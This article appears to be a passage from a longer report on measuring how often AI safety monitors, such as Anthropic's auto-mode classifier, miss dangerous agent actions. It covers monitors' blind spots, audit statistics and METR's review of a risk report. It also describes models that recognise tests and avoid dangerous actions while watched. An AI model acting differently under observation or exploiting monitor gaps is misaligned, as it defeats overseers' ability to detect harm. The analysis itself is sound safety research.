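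The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, varying the instructions, the answer format and whether they asked once or eight times. Each version's score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. The judge with the best score on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, hardly better than flagging at random. Two others flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct notes. Asking eight times, rewording the instructions and having software optimise them didn't produce a usable detector.

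The judge did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this procedure caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another version, which used a single prompt, caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. Fox and colleagues suggest that the open question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check, whereas a list gives it specific questions to answer. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine, in which models that were good at spotting inserted text were far worse at spotting deleted text, even when given the original document.

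How a reviewer can find an agent monitor's misses depends on the kind of failure. A dangerous command that auto mode allowed is still in the transcript, so a reviewer can check each command against what the user asked for. If the agent skipped a precaution, such as making a backup, there is no command to review, so the reviewer would have to list the precautions the task required and look for each one.

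Even the better procedure missed 63% of the omissions, and its false alarms would be a serious problem when positives are rare. If a reviewing model performed equally well on 100,000 allowed actions, of which 100 were dangerous, it would find 37 of the dangerous ones and also flag about 6,200 harmless ones. An analyst could estimate the number of dangerous actions by subtracting the expected false alarms and correcting for the model's misses. But if the true false alarm rate were 6.3% instead of the assumed 6.2%, the estimate would be more than 400 instead of 100.

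### Transcripts and replay

AI monitors have some advantages over answering machine detection. Most call centres in the 2009 study had no recordings of the calls they had cut off, but a saved transcript shows what the user asked for, what the agent did and often what happened next. A reviewer can read it months later and apply a clearer definition of a dangerous action than anyone had at the time.

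That reviewer can also see more than the classifier did. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent nor hostile text on a web page can mislead the classifier. A later reviewer can use both to check, for example, whether the job the agent cancelled belonged to the user.

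Testing is also cheap. The April benchmark took about six hours and cost $16.09 for 127 complete sessions, while a single on/off comparison at a call centre needed two teams of ten agents for at least four hours. An operator can also replay saved actions through a new version of the classifier, without running any commands, to see which decisions change.

Replaying old sessions can show how a new version of the monitor would make single decisions, but not how much harm would have occurred over whole sessions. If the new version blocks the third action in a session, the agent would have acted differently from then on, and the transcript doesn't show how.

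Transcripts are also useful only if the operator is allowed to read them. Anthropic's production comparison used only accounts whose owners had allowed the company to use their data. Customers with sensitive code may be more likely to refuse, and their agents may have more opportunity to do serious damage. Weighting the reviewed sessions cannot correct for sessions that had no chance of review.

Stored records also don't guarantee that anyone will look at them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it hadn't noticed earlier. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks, not auto mode, but error logs in general have the same weakness, because a classifier can't record an error on a case it isn't checking. Daily planted positives would probably have exposed such a gap much sooner.

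### Rare cases and fallible reviewers

The rarity of serious cases cancels much of this advantage. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the actions that reach auto mode's classifier is dangerous, and that the March error rates apply. Among a million actions, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 dangerous ones, miss 17, and block about 4,000 harmless ones. To show a miss rate of 30% or less, a random audit would need about 84,000 checks, none of which found a miss. A call centre would need about 300 error-free recordings to show an error rate of 1% or less.

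Reviewers can use the classifier's two stages to decide where to look first. In this example, the first stage flags about 85,000 actions and the second releases about 81,000 of them. Those 81,000 would include about 10 of the 17 misses, or one in every 7,800 actions. The other 915,000, which the first stage allowed immediately, would include about 7, or one in 140,000. Reviewers would find misses much faster among the released actions, but a complete estimate has to cover the larger group too, because it would contain 40% of the misses.

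Reviewers also have to recognise a miss. Judging an agent's action can require knowing who owns a file, what the user meant and what the command does, whereas listening to a recording is usually enough to tell whether a person answered the phone. The testers who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands didn't know that the study was about spotting them. An auditor would know what to look for, but careful experts disagree too. In the physics study, human experts and a panel of AI models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named the step with the first error, they chose the same step about half the time.

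Expert records can't simply serve as the answer key either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Clear written rules help. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without a rubric, their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two models that used a written rubric reached 0.66, although on a different and larger set of details.

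### Models that recognise tests

Language models may also notice that they are being tested, which answering machine equipment can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Test awareness could distort a measured miss rate in two ways. An agent that recognises a test may avoid the dangerous actions it would take in real use, so the monitor is tested on fewer dangerous actions, and those may be unrepresentative. A monitor that is itself a language model might also be more likely to flag a case that looks artificial. Its miss rate would then be lower on planted cases than on equally dangerous real ones. Using lightly modified real sessions should reduce the problem, but an operator can't easily prove that it has gone.

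The same report argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which are models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Part of the argument relies on monitoring how Anthropic's staff use the models. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR, an independent evaluation group, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

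Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its evidence and reasoning but couldn't search the underlying transcripts for missed cases. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If monitoring would produce much the same results whether the risk was low or somewhat higher, a clean result can't be used to distinguish the two. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on the monitor's miss rate, but it gets weaker as the models improve.
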